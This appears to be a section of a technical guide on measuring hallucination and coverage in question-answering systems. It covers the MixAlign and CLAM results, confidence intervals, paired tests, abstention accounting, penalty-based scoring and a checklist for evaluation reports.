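MixAlign resolves a vague question by matching it to the supplied rows before answering. For the America Open question, a language model extracts the user's conditions ("America Open") and compares them with the values in the matching column. If the match is uncertain, it asks the user, "Is the event you are referring to U.S. Open?" It then discards the rows that don't fit. If several rows remain, as the New York and Los Angeles rows do here, it picks a column that distinguishes them and that an ordinary person would know about, and asks which city hosted the event. MixAlign adds the user's replies to the final prompt along with the rows.

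The paper's first version, from 2023, compared MixAlign with CLAM, the earlier method that asks clarifying questions without using the rows. The results table misprints CLAM as "CALM". The last three columns below are calculated from the two published rates.

| Test | Coverage | Hallucination | Clean | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAM with ordinary retrieval | 28.35% | 79.71% | 0–20.3% | 8.1–28.4% | 0–20.3% |
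| MixAlign | 53.8% | 36.4% | 17.4–53.8% | 0–36.4% | 9.8–46.2% |
| Gold grounding only, 187 answers checked by hand | 95.71% | 1.61% | 94.1–95.7% | 0–1.6% | 2.7–4.3% |

On at least 8% of questions, CLAM gave the gold answer along with something the gold grounding didn't support. Some of these answers may have listed several candidates. On at least 9.8% of questions, MixAlign gave neither the gold answer nor anything unsupported. Most of those replies were probably refusals or vague answers, since this version of the metric counts an answer from the wrong row as a hallucination.

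MixAlign was better than CLAM on both rates by a wide margin, but the possible ranges for the share of clean answers overlap slightly, between 17.4% and 20.3%. For CLAM to match MixAlign, nearly all of MixAlign's hallucinations would have to be in answers that also covered the gold answer, which is very unlikely. Reporting the share of clean answers as well would have removed the doubt.

The models are retired, but the near-perfect result from gold grounding alone still suggests that most errors in the other tests came from choosing among rows or misunderstanding the question.

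The 2024 version measured those difficulties separately, using OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant rows, so each effect is a range of values.

| Change | Coverage (points) | Hallucination (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Add irrelevant rows, with no clarification | −25.7 to −39.4 | +28.1 to +39.8 |
| Add ideal clarifications | +9.6 to +22.2 | −16.2 to −27.1 |
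| Use MixAlign instead of Direct-Ask | +8.1 to +11.7 | −9.0 to −11.8 |
| Use MixAlign instead of Knowledge-Ask | +4.6 to +8.9 | −6.3 to −9.2 |

GPT-4 wrote the ideal clarifications with access to the gold answer and gold row, so their results estimate the most that clarification could achieve. The improvements of "up to 22.2% and 27.1%" in the paper's abstract are for these ideal clarifications, not for MixAlign. MixAlign came close to the ideal results when there were few irrelevant rows, but fell behind by up to 7.7 points on coverage and 9.8 on hallucination when there were many.

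To achieve these gains, MixAlign needed the user's help on roughly four questions in five and added an average of 3.7 model calls and almost five seconds per question. Automatic matching without the user's replies helped only a little.

### Give each rate a margin of error

A test set is a sample of the questions a system could face, and another sample would give slightly different rates. For a rate *p* measured on *N* independent questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

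1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

With 1,173 questions and 68% coverage, the margin of error is about 2.7 points either way. To reduce it to one point, the evaluator would need about 8,400 questions.

Subgroups have much wider margins. Zhang and colleagues split MixAlign's results by the number of columns in the table. Their group sizes add up to 1,174, one more than the dataset contains, but this makes no practical difference. The margins come from the formula.

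| Columns | Questions | Coverage | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 185 | 68.4% ± 6.7 | 27.4% ± 6.4 |
| 4 | 442 | 66.2% ± 4.4 | 28.8% ± 4.2 |
| 5 | 334 | 68.7% ± 5.0 | 28.3% ± 4.8 |
| 6 | 210 | 66.1% ± 6.4 | 32.3% ± 6.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 100% | 0% |

The measured hallucination rate is 4.9 points higher with six columns than with three, but the margin of error on that difference is 9.0 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

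For the three questions with seven columns, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is absurd. It also fails for rates near 0%. In the hand-checked sample, 3 hallucinations in 187 answers would give a range that starts below zero. The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

This gives 0.5% to 4.6% for the hand-checked hallucination rate and 44% to 100% for coverage on the three seven-column questions. If an evaluator finds no hallucinations in *N* answers, the upper limit is, as a rule of thumb, about 3/*N*. Finding none in 100 answers is therefore compatible with a true rate of 3%.

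All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Kovalskii and colleagues' 600 questions probably aren't, because the documents about each development follow the same templates and differ mainly in names and numbers. A system that misreads one template may fail on every question based on it. Turns in the same conversation and several readings of the same vague question are also unlikely to be independent.

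If each group has *m* questions and the verdicts within a group have a correlation of ρ, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). For three-turn conversations with a correlation of 0.3, it grows by about a quarter. When groups vary in size, the evaluator can use a *bootstrap*, which means drawing whole conversations at random with replacement, recalculating the rate, and repeating this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

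The margin covers only the choice of questions. It excludes judge error, and correcting for that error widens the margin. It also excludes variation between runs of the same model, which the evaluator can measure by generating the answers several times. Zhang and colleagues report a single run.

### Compare two systems question by question

When two systems answer the same questions, the evaluator can compare them on each one. This is more sensitive than comparing averages, because a hard question tends to be hard for both systems. Suppose systems X and Y answer 1,173 questions with these invented results for coverage:

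| | Y covers | Y doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| X covers | 668 | 130 |
| X doesn't cover | 76 | 299 |

X covers the gold answer on 798 questions (68.0%) and Y on 744 (63.4%). Their separate 95% intervals, 65.4% to 70.7% and 60.7% to 66.2%, overlap, so a reader might conclude that the difference could be due to chance.

*McNemar's test* ignores the 967 questions on which the systems had the same result, because they don't favor either one. If the systems were equally good, the other 206 questions should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test measures how far the actual split of 130 to 76 is from even:

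(130 − 76)² / (130 + 76) = 14.2

Equally good systems would produce a value this large only about 2 times in 10,000, so this is strong evidence that X has better coverage. The 95% margin for the difference comes from the same counts:

1.96 × √(130 + 76 − (130 − 76)²/1,173) / 1,173 = 0.024

X's lead is therefore 4.6 points, plus or minus 2.4. If the evaluator had treated the results as two unrelated samples, the margin of error would have been 3.8.

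The number of disagreements matters as well as the lead. If the systems had disagreed on 560 questions, with 307 in X's favor and 253 in Y's, X would still lead by 4.6 points, but the test value would fall to 5.2, a value that chance alone would reach or exceed about 2 times in 100. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, an exact coin-toss calculation is safer than this formula.

The evaluator should repeat the comparison for hallucination and for clean answers, since X could do better on coverage but worse on the others. Later researchers can run these tests only if the evaluator publishes the verdicts for each question.

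### Count abstentions separately

A system that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of 0%, but its coverage is also 0%, so reporting both rates exposes the problem. The problem is harder to spot when a system refuses only some questions. The next table starts with an invented system that answers 100 questions. Of its answers, 60 include the gold answer without hallucinating, 30 hallucinate and miss the gold answer, and 10 miss the gold answer without hallucinating. The table then varies how often the system refuses.

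| Behavior | Coverage | Hallucination | Hallucination among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Refuses half the questions at random | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Refuses 25 questions: 20 it would have hallucinated on and 5 it would have answered cleanly | 55% | 10% | 13% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | No attempts |

Random refusals halve the hallucination rate, but the remaining answers are no more reliable than before. The last column shows the difference between random refusals and useful caution, so a report should give both rates, each computed over all questions and over attempted answers.

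Reporting the rates only for attempted answers creates the opposite problem. Baan and colleagues tested a method in which a model generates ten answers to a question, reads them, and decides whether to answer, abstain or ask for clarification. They measured accuracy only on the questions where the model did not abstain, as is standard in research on abstention. With the best of three prompts, Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 60.2%.

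The Qwen3 models improved mainly by abstaining. In principle, a model that answers 33 of 100 questions correctly could get the whole improvement by keeping those answers and declining 45 of the other questions. The abstentions were well chosen, since Qwen3 8B's ordinary answers to the questions it declined in the first round were right only 8.6% of the time. But a user who needs an answer to every question gains much less than the difference between the two accuracy figures.

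A system can also game the metrics by listing every candidate. If both rows count as support, a system that lists the whole Sport column has no hallucinations. It would also get a perfect coverage score without the rule that an unresolved list doesn't cover the gold answer.

The "neither" cell therefore needs at least two parts, one for abstentions and one for wrong, vague or incomplete answers that stay within the supplied material. If the system can ask questions, conversations that reach the turn limit without an answer or an abstention belong in a third part.

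### Scoring rules that discourage guessing

Coverage alone rewards guessing. An abstention scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess has some chance of scoring 1. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of scoring, however unlikely the guess is to be correct. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same case against accuracy-based evaluation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

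Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model the rule in advance. The prompt asks for an answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model that wants the highest score should answer only above the stated threshold. The penalty is 1 point for *t* = 0.5 and 9 points for *t* = 0.9. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

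This scheme has only three outcomes, but an evaluation with both metrics also has answers that cover the gold answer and hallucinate, and the evaluator has to decide how to score them. A strict rule would give 1 point for a clean answer and subtract 1 for any answer with a hallucination. On a scale from −100 to 100, MixAlign's 2023 score would be between −19 and 17, and CLAM's between −80 and −59. MixAlign scores higher for every possible combination of cell values, which the clean share alone couldn't guarantee.

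#### Net scores and hallucination rates

AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge without documents, uses a penalty of 1 point. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tell the models to answer only if they are confident and sort the replies into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and abstained (*a*). They report an index and a hallucination rate:

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

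hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The index counts all the questions, while the hallucination rate leaves out those the model answered correctly. The rate therefore measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. The table compares the two denominators for four models from the original test. The last three index scores and most of the figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published rates.

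| Model | Correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | About 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | About −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | About −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four but still gave more wrong answers than right ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the index also has a weakness, because a model that refused every question would score 0 and rank fourth of the 36 models they tested. In practice, no model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

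Scores have risen a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of answers correct and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. If the formula is unchanged, about 12% of its replies were wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has one of the lowest hallucination rates on the page, 8%, probably because it declines most questions it can't answer correctly.

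A reader who mistook 57% for the share of all answers would badly misjudge Claude Fable 5.2. The version also matters because v1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, lowering most models' scores.

Any formula that combines the two rates determines how much credit a model gets for abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in its overall index and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If these enter the index as listed, a model that refuses every question gets 5 of the 15 available points. A model that attempts every question, with no partially correct answers, needs 50% accuracy to match that score.

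Another way to combine them is to give credit only to responses without material hallucinations. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal tasks on the same site, a response with a material hallucination gets 0 even if it meets every other requirement. This prevents a system from offsetting hallucinations with good coverage. But a refusal also gets 0, so the score again gives a model no reason to abstain. A combined score can be a useful summary, but it can't replace the counts behind it.

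### What the report must state

The results for system X could look like this. All the counts are invented, and the coverage total is the same as in the paired comparison.

| Result | Answers | Share of all 1,173 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 690 | 58.8% ± 2.8 |
| Covers and hallucinates | 108 | 9.2% ± 1.7 |
| Hallucinates only | 210 | 17.9% ± 2.2 |
| Abstains | 120 | 10.2% ± 1.7 |
| Other answers that do neither | 45 | 3.8% ± 1.1 |

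Coverage is 68.0% and the hallucination rate is 27.1%. Among the 1,053 attempted answers, they are 75.8% and 30.2%. To interpret or repeat these results, a reader also needs the following information:

1. **Reference material.** Say which texts count as support, including whether the question, the user's replies and the gold answer do, and how true additions are scored.
2. **Dataset.** Name the version, the number of questions, and any items removed or corrected. Give the number of irrelevant groundings and their source.
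3. **System.** Give the exact model version, the date, the number of runs and the full prompt, including any instructions about length or abstaining.
4. **Clarification.** Describe the user simulator and what it knows. Report how often the system asked for clarification and how many questions it asked.
5. **Coverage rule.** Explain how hedges, lists of candidates and partly correct answers are scored.
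6. **Judge.** Give its model version, its prompts and its error rates on human-labeled answers, and say whether the published rates are corrected for those errors.
7. **Cells.** Publish the count in each of the four cells, with abstentions separate from other answers that do neither.
8. **Denominators.** Give both rates for all questions and for attempted answers, and report unanswerable questions separately.
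9. **Answer length.** Give the average number of claims per answer and the share of claims without support.
10. **Uncertainty.** Give an interval for each rate, the number of questions in each subgroup, and the method used for questions that belong together.
11. **Comparisons.** For each pair of systems, give the number of questions on which only one of them succeeded.
12. **Individual results.** Release every question, answer and verdict, or explain why they have to stay private.
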